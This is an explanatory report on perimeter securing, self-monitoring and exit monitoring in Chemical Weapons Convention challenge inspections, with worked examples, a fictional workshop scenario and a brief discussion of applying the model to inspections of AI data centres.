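# Perimeter Securing and Exit Monitoring in Chemical Weapons Challenge Inspections, and Their Use at AI Facilities

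## What is a challenge inspection, and why does it start at the fence?

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a treaty that came into force in 1997. Its 193 member states have promised never to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any they own. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, sends inspectors to check that they comply. Most of this work is routine. States declare their weapons stores, their old weapons plants and certain chemical factories. Inspectors visit those sites to check the declarations, but a state that meant to cheat would presumably do so at a site it had not declared.

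The challenge inspection exists for that case. Under Article IX of the Convention, a member state that suspects a violation (the requesting state) can demand a short-notice inspection of any site, declared or not, in another member state (the inspected state). The inspected state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states, can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention.

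The detailed rules are in Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex, which appears on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site as *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. The Director-General, who heads the OPCW's permanent staff (the Technical Secretariat), picks the inspectors from a special list and keeps the team as small as the job permits. Nobody from the requesting or the inspected state may serve on it. The requesting state may send one observer, who can talk to its embassy throughout and make recommendations to the team. The observer sees only as much of the site as the inspected state chooses to show.

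The request has to state the country, the airport or port where the team will arrive (the point of entry), the size and type of the site, and the suspicion and the information behind it. The requesting state can withhold the site's location, which is the main element of surprise, until shortly before the Director-General has to pass it on, 12 hours before the team's planned arrival.

### Why the fence comes first

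Inspectors may have to wait up to four and a half days after the team arrives before they can enter a suspect site. The site may be a military base or a commercial plant with secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, so its government will want to settle what the inspectors may see before letting them in. The people who run the site know what the inspectors are looking for, and during the wait they could remove the munitions or production equipment in a few lorries.

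The drafters dealt with this by letting the two sides negotiate how far the inspectors may go inside, but not whether anyone watches the exits. That watch begins while the negotiation is still going on. During this perimeter phase, the two sides settle a boundary around the site, somebody records the vehicles leaving across it, and the inspectors work in a narrow strip outside it. The purpose is to keep the evidence on the site until the inspectors can get to it.

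All the deadlines run from the team's arrival at the point of entry.

| Hours from arrival | What has to happen by then |
|---|---|
| −12 | The Director-General gives the inspected state the request and the location of the site |
| 0 | The team arrives and tells the inspected state what its mandate is |
| +12 | The inspected state starts recording vehicles that leave the site (self-monitoring) |
| +24 | Talks about the perimeter at the point of entry end; at a declared facility, the team is already at the perimeter |
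| +36 | At any other site, the team is at the perimeter and begins its own exit monitoring |
| +108 | Any remaining dispute about the perimeter is over, and the inspected state gives access inside the boundary that the requesting state drew |
| +192 | The 84 hours of inspection run out, if access came at the last permitted moment and the inspected state agrees to no extension |

The 108-hour deadline is the sum of two shorter limits, 36 hours and 72 hours. If the two sides cannot agree on a boundary at the point of entry, the inspected state must still take the team, by +36 hours at the latest, to the boundary it has proposed. They may continue negotiating there for another 72 hours, after which the inspected state's boundary prevails. The state can therefore spend the whole period disputing the boundary (the next section covers the rules for drawing it) without delaying the deadline for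 letting the inspectors in.

The early rows matter more for evidence. A state that takes all the time it is allowed will know the location for at least 24 hours, from −12 to +12, before anyone must record what leaves. For up to 24 hours after that, the only record may be the one its own officials make. The state need not let inspectors reach the exits of an undeclared site until two full days after it learned the location. The treaty's term for what the inspectors then do is "securing the site", which overstates what a watch can achieve when it starts this late.

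Inspectors can enter declared facilities sooner, because the OPCW already holds a boundary for them and there is less to argue about. At a declared weapons store, weapons production plant or chemical factory, the briefing and the discussion of the inspection plan may take no more than three hours once the team is at the final perimeter, so inspectors could be inside by +27, compared with +108 at an undeclared site. At a declared weapons-development site, such as a laboratory or proving ground, the limit is 12 hours, so they could be inside by +36.

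Exit monitoring does not stop a site's staff from destroying evidence inside the fence, for example by burning papers or neutralising a chemical agent. A neutralised agent can still leave traces, though, because toxic agents break down into other compounds that can linger in soil, drains and wall surfaces. The inspectors may take wipes and samples of air, soil and effluent from the strip outside the perimeter before they enter the site.

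### Managed access

Once inside, the inspectors work under managed access, which is negotiated, partial access that lets the inspected state protect secrets unrelated to the suspicion. Its officials may remove sensitive papers from offices, shroud equipment, log off computers, limit how many buildings the inspectors may choose to enter, or in exceptional cases admit only one inspector to a room. But the state must allow the greatest degree of access it can. Where it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden object has no bearing on the suspicion, for instance by lifting part of a shroud or letting an inspector look in from the doorway. It may not use managed access to conceal a violation. The inspectors must start with the least intrusive methods and may not collect information that is clearly irrelevant. Their report must assess how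 much access and cooperation they received, so a government that obstructs them can expect other member states to learn of it.

### Why the question comes up for AI

No treaty provides for inspections of this kind at AI facilities. But a government that signed an agreement to limit the training or use of powerful AI systems would want some way to act on a suspicion about a particular building in another country. It would face the same difficulty as the drafters of Article IX, because the building's owner would have legitimate secrets to protect and evidence could be removed while lawyers negotiated.

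Four terms are enough to describe that evidence. An accelerator is a chip, such as a GPU, built for the calculations that train and run AI models. A server is the computer that houses accelerators, typically several, along with ordinary processors, memory and network connections. It usually sits in a rack with many others. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, stored as files that anyone with access can copy. Egress is data leaving a facility over its network connections.

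Like the items that the chemical weapons rules were written to catch, accelerators and servers are physical objects that somebody has to carry out. The rules fit model weights much less well, because weights can leave by cable, undetected by cameras at the gate, and copying them leaves nothing missing. Deleting a file also leaves no residue in the soil for an inspector to sample. Managed access is harder to apply too. A chemical company can reasonably protect unrelated secrets by shrouding computers and logging them off, but in a data centre the computers are what the inspectors came to see. Later sections discuss how much of the chemical weapons model still applies despite these differences.

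### A power that no state has used

A more basic problem with the precedent is that nobody has ever carried out a challenge inspection. The OPCW's Director-General reported in *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (7 July 2025) that no member state had requested one since the Convention came into force in 1997. No state had requested an investigation of alleged use either, which is the Convention's separate procedure for reported attacks. Governments had instead turned to ad hoc missions, which the OPCW has run in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and the United Kingdom. Knowledge of how the perimeter rules work in practice comes only from exercises and from stand-offs under other arrangements.

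States do use a milder part of Article IX. Its fourth paragraph lets a member put questions to another member through the Executive Council, and the other has ten days to reply. France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom filed a joint request of this kind on 5 March 2026, and Russia responded eight days later, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). These exchanges take place in writing and don't involve sending inspectors to a site.

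Sudan is the case to watch. In April 2025 the United States announced that it had determined that Sudan's government used chemical weapons in 2024, during the country's civil war. That June Mauritania invoked the fourth paragraph. Its *Note Verbale* (2025) asked whether anyone had used chemical weapons in the conflict, whether Sudan possessed any, and how Sudan's national committee investigating the allegations could be impartial when the foreign ministry had already said it did not believe them. In March 2026 the United States' *Statement on Agenda Item 6 (f)* (2026) asked Sudan to declare any production facilities and chemical munitions. The national committee's interim report, which went to the Executive Council in July, found no evidence for the allegations at the places the committee had examined. The American ambassador responded by calling for "unhindered, transparent access" for the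 OPCW, according to *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use* (Flatoff, 2026). Sudan's foreign ministry replied that it had invited American experts to come and check and had heard nothing back.

The allegations became more specific in September 2026, when the Washington Post published material pointing to a stockpile of 290 chemical munitions and two sites linked to making and testing them, according to allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026). The material came from Middle Eastern security officials, who may have had their own reasons for supplying it. Sudan denies using chemical weapons. Specialists the Post consulted thought the material credible, but cautioned that settling the matter would require access to the sites and witnesses and verification of physical evidence.

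Sudan's case, with an alleged stockpile, two suspect sites and a government that denies everything, is very nearly the situation Article IX was written for. On 23 November 2026 the Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told the annual conference of member states that some of them had asked for clarification on Sudan under Article IX, and that she had offered Sudan technical help with its own investigation, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026). Public reporting up to the end of November gives no sign that any state has requested a challenge inspection. If one did, Sudan would learn the location only later, but it would know of the request at once. It sits on the Executive Council until May 2027, and the Council receives each request at the same time as the Director-General.

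### Could the OPCW carry one out?

In mid-2025 the OPCW was ready to carry out a challenge inspection, with some reservations. Its staff train for the task. According to the Director-General's July note, 13 inspectors had practised complex scenarios with live chemical agents in Slovakia that May, and 16 people had attended a workshop on the practical side of challenge inspections and investigations of alleged use. The OPCW also keeps equipment ready for a team to take, and it had set up an Office of Special Missions to run all its non-routine operations.

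Most of the weak points were in the paperwork member states owe. Of the 193 members, 51 had not designated a point of entry, the place from which every deadline in the table runs. Twenty had given no usable information about visas for inspectors, and another 29 issued visas valid for a year or less, although the Convention calls for at least two years. Only 51 had given permanent clearance for the OPCW's non-scheduled aircraft, and 107 had supplied no record of the radio frequencies a team could use. Gaps like these could delay a team and also give the government early warning. A government that has to issue visas or clear a flight learns that inspectors are coming, perhaps well before the 12 hours' notice the treaty guarantees it.

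Since then, money has become the larger worry. In November 2026 the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its full contribution for the year, according to Deutsch's *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). Dallafior called the situation "precarious" and told staff that operational activities would pause in December. She said the pause would start on 1 December unless overdue contributions arrived, according to Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织总干事：财务陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暂停部分工作* (2026). The United States had separately halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons, according to Koblentz's *Chemical Security Is National Security* (2026). The United States has pressed harder than any other government for access in Sudan, but its arrears have also done the most to weaken the inspectors.

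Part X lets a state with such doubts ask the Director-General, before filing a request, to confirm that the Secretariat can act on it immediately. If she concludes that it no longer can, she may ask the Executive Council to fix the problem. A state thinking of challenging Sudan in December 2026 would have good reason to ask, though in most years the question would have been close to a formality.

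## How is the perimeter agreed?

The state that requests a challenge inspection draws the first boundary. The inspected state can accept it or propose a larger one. The inspectors can argue against the larger boundary, but the inspected state has the final say. The inspectors still have a right to enter the area that the requesting state first drew, so the inspected state cannot avoid inspection by changing the boundary.

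### The requested perimeter

Paragraphs 7 to 9 and 14 to 22 of Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* set out the procedure. The requesting state must identify the site as specifically as it can, using a site diagram tied to a reference point, with coordinates to the nearest second if possible. If it can, it also sends a map and a diagram of the boundary it wants, called the requested perimeter. One second of latitude is about 31 metres, so coordinates alone will not show which side of a road the line runs on. The standard form for the notice, in the OPCW's *Notification Formats in Challenge Inspection* (1997), has space for optional details that would help, such as maps with a scale and a perimeter tied to characteristic points on the ground.

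Paragraph 8 sets three rules for drawing the perimeter. The line must run at least 10 metres outside any building or other structure. It must not cut through an existing security enclosure, such as a fenced compound. It must also run at least 10 metres outside any such enclosure that the requesting state wants to include. If the requesting state gets this wrong, perhaps because it lacks information about the site, the inspection team redraws the line.

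The 10-metre gap protects the inspected state, according to the U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis*, a commentary on the whole treaty. Without it, a requesting state could draw the perimeter along the outer walls of a single laboratory. The inspected state must provide access inside the requested perimeter, so it would arguably have to open the laboratory. The gap ensures that the perimeter always includes some open ground, where the inspected state can admit inspectors while it negotiates access to the building.

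A requesting state with good intelligence can still ask for a small perimeter. On the American reading, the perimeter may lie wholly inside the outer fence of a large base. A small perimeter is harder to draw on a crowded site. If the 10-metre gap also applies to buildings outside the perimeter, the line cannot pass between two buildings less than 20 metres apart, and a requesting state that wants to include one would have to include both. The treaty text does not settle whether the gap applies to those buildings, though the U.S. commentary, in discussing the inspected state's counter-proposal, applies it only to structures inside the requested perimeter.

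Sites in several pieces are also awkward, because the requesting state must draw one continuous line around them all, according to Tucker's *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2002). These are the proceedings of a Washington workshop at which 28 experts from eight countries talked through an imaginary inspection. The experts also expected that a faxed map would leave out much of the detail on the ground, so the two sides may disagree about which side of a road the line follows. They treated clearing up such a confusion as separate from proposing a new boundary. This matters because a clarified line is still the requested perimeter, with all the rights of access that go with it.

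### Acceptance or a counter-proposal

If the inspected state accepts the requested perimeter, it becomes the final perimeter no later than 24 hours after the inspection team arrives at the point of entry. The state must bring the team to the perimeter within 36 hours of that arrival. It may start the journey as early as 12 hours after the arrival, before it has decided on the perimeter, which allows up to 24 hours to reach a remote site.

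If the state does not accept, it must propose an alternative perimeter by the same 24-hour deadline. The alternative has to contain the whole of the requested perimeter. The state can therefore move the line outwards, but it cannot leave out the building under suspicion. The alternative should also follow the drawing rules in paragraph 8, run close to the surrounding security barrier if there is one, and bear a close relationship to the requested perimeter, allowing for terrain and man-made boundaries. Under paragraph 17, the state should try to show that close relationship by meeting at least two of three tests:

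- Area: the alternative perimeter does not extend to a significantly greater area.
- Distance: it runs a short, uniform distance from the requested perimeter.
- Visibility: at least part of the requested perimeter is visible from it.

None of these tests sets a numerical limit. The U.S. government explains that fixed limits would have reduced flexibility, and that the drafters expected the two lines to be close in almost all cases. But it adds that a state only "should" meet the tests, so the state may put its line "wherever it wishes" as long as the requested perimeter is inside. This reading suited Washington, which wanted freedom to move the line for constitutional reasons. A stricter reader could reply that a state should at least have a reason for departing from what the text calls the rule. That would probably make little difference in practice, because the inspectors cannot impose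 a different line.

The two sides negotiate the perimeter in two rounds, first at the point of entry, where talks must end by +24, and then at the alternative perimeter. The inspected state can skip the first round by waiting until +24 to propose the alternative perimeter. For the second round, it must give the team prompt access to that perimeter so that both sides can see the ground they are discussing. If they still disagree after 72 hours, the alternative perimeter becomes the final perimeter.

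The 72 hours run from the team's actual arrival at the site. If the team arrived 20 hours after reaching the point of entry, the dispute would end by hour 92, but the inspected state could still keep the team outside until hour 108.

### Checking that it is the right place

The inspected state provides the transport, so a dishonest state could drive the inspectors to the wrong site. Paragraph 22 gives the team the right to use approved location-finding equipment, to have it installed as the team directs, and to check its position against landmarks on maps. The inspected state must help. The equipment list Tucker prints for the imaginary inspection includes a rugged GPS receiver, five compasses, five pairs of binoculars and tape measures. GPS is accurate enough to confirm that the team has reached the right factory, but a tape measure would be better for applying the 10-metre rule.

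### Declared facilities

A declared facility already has a boundary on file with the OPCW, called the declared perimeter. If the requested perimeter matches it or lies inside it, the declared perimeter automatically becomes the final one. The inspected state may agree to shrink it to fit a smaller request. If the requested perimeter extends well beyond the declared one, the ordinary rules apply, including those on the alternative perimeter and the 72-hour default.

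At a chemical works, "declared facility" means the declared plant and excludes the site around it, as the U.S. government notes, so a challenge inspection of a suspect warehouse next door would follow the ordinary rules. The term also excludes "other chemical production facilities", which make large quantities of organic chemicals that are not on the treaty's control lists. These sites are usually small and multipurpose, and their flexibility makes them easier to convert to weapons production, as Bertha notes in *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2021). States have to declare them, and the OPCW inspects some of them routinely, but in a challenge inspection they get the same slow timetable as an undeclared site, which seems poorly matched to the risk they pose.

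### A worked example

For example, suppose the requested site is a square with 1 km sides. The inspected state first proposes an alternative square perimeter 50 metres further out on every side, then one 200 metres further out.

| | Requested perimeter | 50 m further out | 200 m further out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each side | 1.0 km | 1.1 km | 1.4 km |
| Area | 1.00 km² | 1.21 km² (+21%) | 1.96 km² (+96%) |
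| Length of boundary | 4.0 km | 4.4 km (+10%) | 5.6 km (+40%) |
| Area test | n/a | Probably met | Not met |
| Distance test | n/a | Met | Arguable |
| Visibility test | n/a | Met on open ground | Met on open ground |

The 50-metre proposal is easy to defend. The distance is uniform and no greater than the width of the perimeter band, the strip outside the line where inspectors may work before they enter. Part of the requested perimeter will also be visible from the proposed one, unless trees or buildings block the view. The proposal would then meet two of the tests, even if the inspectors object that it encloses a fifth more ground.

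The 200-metre proposal nearly doubles the area, so it fails the area test on any ordinary meaning of "significantly greater", and the state must meet both of the other tests. The visibility test is easy to meet, because a view of one stretch of the requested perimeter is enough. The outcome then depends on whether 200 metres is "short". The inspectors could point out that it is a fifth of the width of the site, and the state could answer that it is a walk of two or three minutes. A state could quite possibly double the search area and still claim to have met two of the three tests. Part X names no one to settle the disagreement, and the 72 hours keep running while the two sides argue.

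The area test also depends heavily on the size of the site. Moving the line out by 50 metres around a compound 100 metres square would quadruple the area, while moving it out by 200 metres around a base 5 km square would add only about 17%. The test therefore protects inspectors most at small sites and very little at large ones, where a state could add several square kilometres and defend the increase fairly easily.

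### Why a state may want a larger line

The workshop experts recognised that an innocent state may want to keep inspectors away from sensitive buildings while they wait outside. If the requested perimeter is 10 metres from a wall, inspectors in the perimeter band could take air samples just outside it. Moving the perimeter 50 metres further out would keep them at least 60 metres from the wall. A government may also prefer the band to fall on public land, where the inspectors' presence raises fewer constitutional problems.

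The inspected state may also have a less innocent reason to enlarge the perimeter, which Tucker calls dilution. A larger area has more places to hide things removed from a suspect building. Inspectors who lack good intelligence about which buildings matter already face a hard search, and the extra ground makes it harder. If a team spread its 84 hours of inspection evenly over the whole area inside the line, the time per hectare in the worked example would fall by 17% with the 50-metre extension and by 49% with the 200-metre one. A sensible team would concentrate on the likely buildings, but to do that it needs to know which they are.

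The monitoring also has a gap. Until the inspectors reach the site, the inspected state has to record vehicles leaving the requested perimeter. When the inspectors arrive at the alternative perimeter, they start watching the exits there and, on the U.S. government's reading, the state's own duty to monitor ends. A lorry could then carry drums from a suspect building into the added ground without crossing a line that anyone has to watch. With the 200-metre extension, the added ground comes to 96 hectares.

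However, enlarging the perimeter also enlarges the area where the inspected state must provide access, because paragraph 38 covers the final perimeter as well as the requested one. Suppose that a secret hangar stands 30 metres outside the requested perimeter. Inspectors in the band could walk up to it. Moving the perimeter 100 metres further out would keep them away for a few days, but would also put the hangar inside the area they may ask to inspect. The state could still protect the hangar under managed access, but would have the usual duty to try to show that it was irrelevant.

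### Why inspectors may accept it

The inspectors know that the inspected state's proposed perimeter will be adopted if they keep refusing it. While they negotiate at the point of entry, no independent observer is watching the site's gates. A larger perimeter may even be easier to watch if it follows a fence or a river with few crossings. The workshop experts thought a team would have to weigh the risk that a larger perimeter would dilute the inspection against the delay from further talks.

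The instructions written for the imaginary team were stricter than that. They allowed the team leader to accept an alternative or negotiate a compromise on four conditions: the inspected state could show that the requested perimeter broke the drawing rules; the alternative conformed to paragraph 17 and did not hinder the inspection; the change substantially improved exit monitoring; and the team could still inspect effectively with the resources it had. Because the list joins these conditions with "and", a literal reading would oblige the team to reject a reasonable alternative whenever the requesting state had followed the drawing rules, even though the same alternative would be imposed three days later. A real Director-General would probably want to give the team leader more latitude. The team was also told to negotiate for some inspectors to go to the requested perimeter as soon as possible.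 This looks more useful, because those inspectors could help monitor the exits and describe the disputed ground to the team leader.

Inspectors lose less than they might by accepting a larger perimeter, because paragraphs 38 and 39 require the inspected state to give access within the requested perimeter by +108, whatever the outcome of the perimeter negotiations. This guarantee has limits. Masahiko Asada, a professor of international law, writes in a chapter of Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006) that access within the requested perimeter as such is unrestricted, but access to any particular building or area inside it is subject to negotiation. He also cites other arms control experts' view that the wait of roughly 120 hours from notice to entry may not ruin an inspection, since modern equipment can find traces in a reaction vessel even after extensive cleaning. Whether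 the inspectors could reach the vessel would then matter more than when they did. The argument is weaker for a stockpile, because sealed munitions can be removed intact by lorry.

### The Chamberlain scenario

The 2002 workshop's imaginary inspection shows how these rules might work together. The United States suspects the fictional country D.I.R.E. of making chemical weapons at the Chamberlain Facility, an undeclared chemical complex of about 700 acres (2.8 square km) with some 50 structures. A railway, a highway and a river run alongside it. The United States proposes a perimeter that runs between the fence and the railway, between the fence and the highway, and along the river shore.

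D.I.R.E. receives the site's name and coordinates 13 hours before the first inspectors land. It receives no map or site diagram, although paragraph 7 calls for a diagram. The team leader is due to hand over the requested perimeter at a meeting an hour after arrival.

| Local time | Hours from arrival | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 July, 17:00 | 0 | An advance team of four lands, and D.I.R.E. makes this the official time of arrival |
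| 3 July, 09:00 | +16 | D.I.R.E. proposes an alternative perimeter |
| 3 July, 10:00 | +17 | OPCW managers in The Hague tell the team to accept it with one change |
| 3 July, 21:00 | +28 | With all 30 inspectors present and their equipment checked, D.I.R.E. agrees to the change |
| 4 July, 02:00 | +33 | The team reaches the site after a five-hour drive |
| 4 July, 05:00 | +36 | The briefing ends, and D.I.R.E. says that the inspectors may enter at +108 |
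| 7 July, 05:00 | +108 | The inspectors enter |

D.I.R.E.'s perimeter is larger than the American one. It follows the outside edge of the railway track bed, the south side of the highway and the western shore of the river. Much of the perimeter band is therefore on public rights of way, apart from small areas in two nearby towns. This looks like a mild case under paragraph 17, since the line stays near the original and follows existing features. The only change the OPCW wants is to move the line to the river's eastern shore.

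The dispute was small, and the OPCW's side of it took an hour. The next 11 hours passed because D.I.R.E. refused to let the advance team leave the point of entry until the other 26 inspectors had landed and its officials had examined the equipment. According to Tucker, D.I.R.E. was within its rights, because a state can let some of the advance team go ahead if it wants to look cooperative, but has no duty to. Tucker also says that checking every item can take four to six hours.

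The agreement at +28 came four hours after the treaty's limit for talks at the point of entry. Under the rules, D.I.R.E. should have ended the discussion at +24 and taken the team to the alternative perimeter, even though the question of the river was unresolved. The drive took five hours, so the inspectors could have been at the gates by +29 if they had left at once. They therefore lost up to four hours of monitoring, while D.I.R.E. lost nothing by the delay because it still delivered them three hours before the +36 deadline.

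The team then spent 75 hours outside the fence, from +33 to +108, nearly as long as the 84 hours it would have inside. It spent none of that time negotiating the perimeter, because the two sides had agreed on it before they left the airport. But the agreement did not bring entry forward. If the team had rejected D.I.R.E.'s line and reached the site at the same hour, the 72-hour default would have ended the dispute at +105, and the inspectors would still have gone in by +108. Inspectors who concede a larger line to save time should get something definite in return, such as an earlier departure for the site or an earlier hour of entry, neither of which the team got in the scenario.

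D.I.R.E. told the inspectors that it was following the Convention, but paragraph 39 calls for access "as soon as possible", with 108 hours as the outer limit. The US Department of Defense nevertheless regards the full 108 hours as an absolute right of the inspected state, a view that Tucker describes as controversial. Inspectors could not conclude much from a 108-hour delay alone. An honest government might need much of that time to find out who owns the site, get a decent map and protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, and a dishonest one could give the same reasons.

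## What must the inspected state record before the inspectors arrive?

Until the inspection team reaches the perimeter, anyone watching the exits normally works for the government under suspicion. Under paragraphs 23 and 24 of Part X, in the text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the inspected state must begin self-monitoring by +12, which means collecting "factual information of all vehicular exit activity" at every exit from the requested perimeter. It must give the inspectors this information when they reach the alternative or final perimeter, whichever comes first.

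### Which exits and vehicles count

The state must record all land, air and water vehicles leaving the site, including lorries, trains, barges, helicopters and staff cars. Paragraph 30 bars inspectors from searching personal passenger vehicles on their way out, but the state must still record them. The state need not record people leaving on foot or anything that leaves through a pipe or cable. It also need not record vehicles coming in, which makes the record less useful. Without arrival times, the record will not show whether a lorry that left at 3 a.m. had been on the site for ten minutes or a month.

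Finding all the exits may take some work. The Chamberlain Facility, the imaginary chemical complex in Tucker's workshop proceedings, has three road gates and a rail gate, but one side is a river shore where a small boat could put in at many places. If the requesting state draws its line inside a large military base, the line may have no gates, only roads that cross it. The inspected state would then need to post somebody at each road.

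The state may also receive the line late. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a US Commerce Department bulletin for companies, the inspectors present the line when they arrive at the point of entry. At Chamberlain they were due to present it an hour after landing, which left the host government 11 hours to find the crossings and staff them. This is a fair reason for not starting the duty at the moment of notice, but it is weaker where a site has a single fence and a few gates, because officials could start logging at those gates from the coordinates alone.

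The state's record covers the requested perimeter even when the inspectors will later monitor a wider one, so a vehicle logged as having left may still be inside the inspectors' perimeter. For example, a lorry might cross the requested perimeter an hour before the team arrives and park between the two lines. Inspectors who notice this can ask to see the lorry. The log may be their only account of what moved from the suspect buildings into the ground between the perimeters.

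### What satisfies the duty

The state can hand over traffic logs, photographs, video recordings or data from chemical evidence equipment that the inspection team supplies. Any one of these is enough, so a guard keeping a handwritten log at each exit would suffice. Paragraph 24 does not specify what a log entry must contain. A state could arguably write "lorry, 14:20" and leave out the number plate, load and destination. The imaginary team's leader had instructions to request cargo manifests for all departing military and commercial vehicles, aircraft and boats. Manifests would supply much of the missing detail, but the state's duty to record does not cover them.

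The inspection team's own equipment would probably produce the most trustworthy data, but it is unlikely to arrive in time. In the Chamberlain scenario, the equipment lands more than 23 hours after the advance team. It reaches the site no sooner than the inspectors, who arrive 21 hours after self-monitoring has to start.

The state may instead meet its obligation by letting one or more inspectors keep the logs, take the photographs or run the cameras independently. The inspectors cannot insist on this.

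At Chamberlain, the host government proposes to hand over the record gate by gate. Its drivers would drop a group of inspectors at each of the four gates, and the logs and videotapes would go to the team leader for review. If one camera had run at each gate since +12, there would be 84 hours of tape. One person could review it at eight times normal speed in about ten and a half hours, which is manageable during the three days the team has to wait outside.

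### The hours that nobody has to record

The table compares the longest delays the treaty allows, assuming the minimum notice, with those in the Chamberlain scenario. Clock times are in hours after the team arrives at the point of entry.

| | Undeclared site | Declared facility | Chamberlain |
|---|---|---|---|
| State learns the location | −12 | −12 | −13 |
| State must start recording | +12 | +12 | +12 |
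| Inspectors reach the perimeter | +36 | +24 | +33 |
| Time with no duty to record | 24 hours | 24 hours | 25 hours |
| Time with only the state's record | 24 hours | 12 hours | 21 hours |
| Total before inspectors are watching | 48 hours | 36 hours | 46 hours |

If a state starts recording only at the deadline, at least the first 24 hours go unrecorded. Earlier notice or a late flight lengthens the period in which the state has no duty to record. The Chamberlain advance team, for example, landed 40 minutes behind schedule.

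A declared facility's earlier deadline halves the period covered only by the state's record, but it doesn't shorten the unrecorded first 24 hours, which make up half the total at an undeclared site and two-thirds at a declared one. The advantage can also disappear. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's timetable, inspectors reach a declared facility at +36 if the two sides have agreed on an alternative perimeter. They reach an undeclared site by +24 if the state accepts the requested perimeter, which is 12 hours earlier than the treaty requires.

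A state could move a great deal out of a site in a day. If one lorry left through a single gate every half hour, 48 loads of 20 tonnes each would remove 960 tonnes. Loading might take longer than driving, but the state could prepare for it.

A guilty state may also have more than a day, because it does not need to be told which site is under suspicion. The experts at Tucker's workshop expected such a state to hear of the request early. In their scenario, the request reaches The Hague roughly two days before self-monitoring must start and nearly three days before any inspector arrives at a gate.

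### Is the state's own record worth anything?

The OPCW considered self-monitoring "utterly lacking in credibility", according to Tucker's 2002 proceedings. The proceedings give no reasons and, because the discussion was not for attribution, name no speaker, so this could have been a settled institutional view or one official's blunt summary of it. The reason is probably that the people who might remove the evidence also write the log. The OPCW had also excluded digital cameras from its approved inspection equipment at the time, because electronic images were too easy to manipulate. Yet the treaty lets a state meet its duty with video from its own cameras, and faking video has become much easier since 2002.

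However, a careful violator would have little need to falsify the log, because it could clear the site during the unrecorded day and keep an accurate log afterward. The late start therefore seems a bigger defect than the state's control of the record. Even if inspectors could prove that every entry was true, they would not know what had left the site in the 24 hours before the log began.

The record is more useful against a state that reacts slowly or has too much to move in a day. It commits the state to a version of events before the state knows what anyone else has seen. The requesting state may have satellite images from the same hours, and would be wise not to mention them until the inspectors have the log. The workshop experts also wanted people on the team who could audit production records, log books, overtime sheets, purchase orders and invoices. Anyone who left four lorries out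 of the gate log would have to make sure that none of these documents mentioned them, and that the guards and drivers told the same story in interviews.

Gaps in the records can also be informative. Chamberlain employs about 600 people and runs two shifts a day, so the log for a normal Wednesday should show many cars leaving. If it showed none, or if the tape from one gate stopped for 40 minutes, the inspectors would have something specific to ask about. The explanation might be innocent, since guards forget things and cameras fail, especially when officials set up the system in a few hours. A gap would not prove a violation, but it would help the team decide where to look first.

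Part X does not oblige the state to create a record for the day after the notice, but some evidence may still exist because many industrial sites and military bases routinely log lorries or run security cameras. The imaginary team had instructions to ask for all on-site records that could be relevant to the transfer of chemicals. If a site normally logged every lorry, its managers would find it hard to explain why only that day's pages were missing. An honest state should therefore save its gate footage from the moment it gets the notice and offer it to the inspectors, even though the treaty does not require this.

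### Sending a few inspectors ahead

The workshop's remedy was to send a small advance team ahead of the main group. The team would begin discussing the perimeter at the point of entry, then move to the site to start monitoring. It should have one person for each entrance plus one more, presumably the leader, who may have to stay at the airport to negotiate. Chamberlain has four gates, so the team should have five people. In the scenario it has four, including the leader, which leaves one gate uncovered if the leader stays behind.

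Even the full five could not watch all four gates for long. Four of them could each cover a gate for 12 hours, but there would be no second shift to relieve them. The state could reduce the burden by sealing some exits, as happens later in the scenario, when only two road gates need watching around the clock.

An advance team could still save a lot of time. If the four inspectors in the scenario had left the airport at +2, after an hour's meeting with their hosts, a five-hour drive would have brought them to the site at +7. That is 26 hours before the team actually got there and five hours before the state had to record anything. The time from notice to the first independent observation would have fallen from 46 hours to 20. An advance team cannot remove the 12 or more hours before arrival, because they come from the notice period.

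The state can refuse all this, as the host government does in the scenario when it keeps the first arrivals at the airport, so the remedy works best with governments that have the least to hide.

### How governments prepare

The American armed forces treat self-monitoring as one of the first tasks. A March instruction from the Department of the Air Force (2026) provides for a Base Assistance Team of treaty specialists who go to the challenged base to advise its commander. The team must deploy within 12 hours of formal notification. The first member to arrive acts as team chief and works through the tasks in a fixed order: the perimeter, then self-monitoring, then the inspectors' mandate. This order makes sense because the team cannot list the exits until it knows where the perimeter runs.

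If notice comes at −12 and the specialists leave at the last permitted moment, they set off as the inspectors land and have only 12 hours to travel and start the recording. An earlier U.S. Air Force instruction (2019), with a supplement for its forces in Europe and Africa, provides for trained responders based in those regions because specialists based in the United States "face significant delays" in getting there. A response cell in the Pentagon advises the base in the meantime. The self-monitoring group's first task is to write a plan, and an inspection manual supplies ready-made checklists, briefings and memos.

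The Air Force now rehearses all this less often. In 2019 it required two exercises a year in the continental United States, plus others abroad and at contractor-run plants. The Department of the Air Force now requires one event every two years for particular activities and one every three years for the timeline, plus one overseas and one at a contractor-run plant every three years. This schedule may be proportionate for a type of inspection that has never happened, but a base that has not practised recently could easily miss an exit during the first night.

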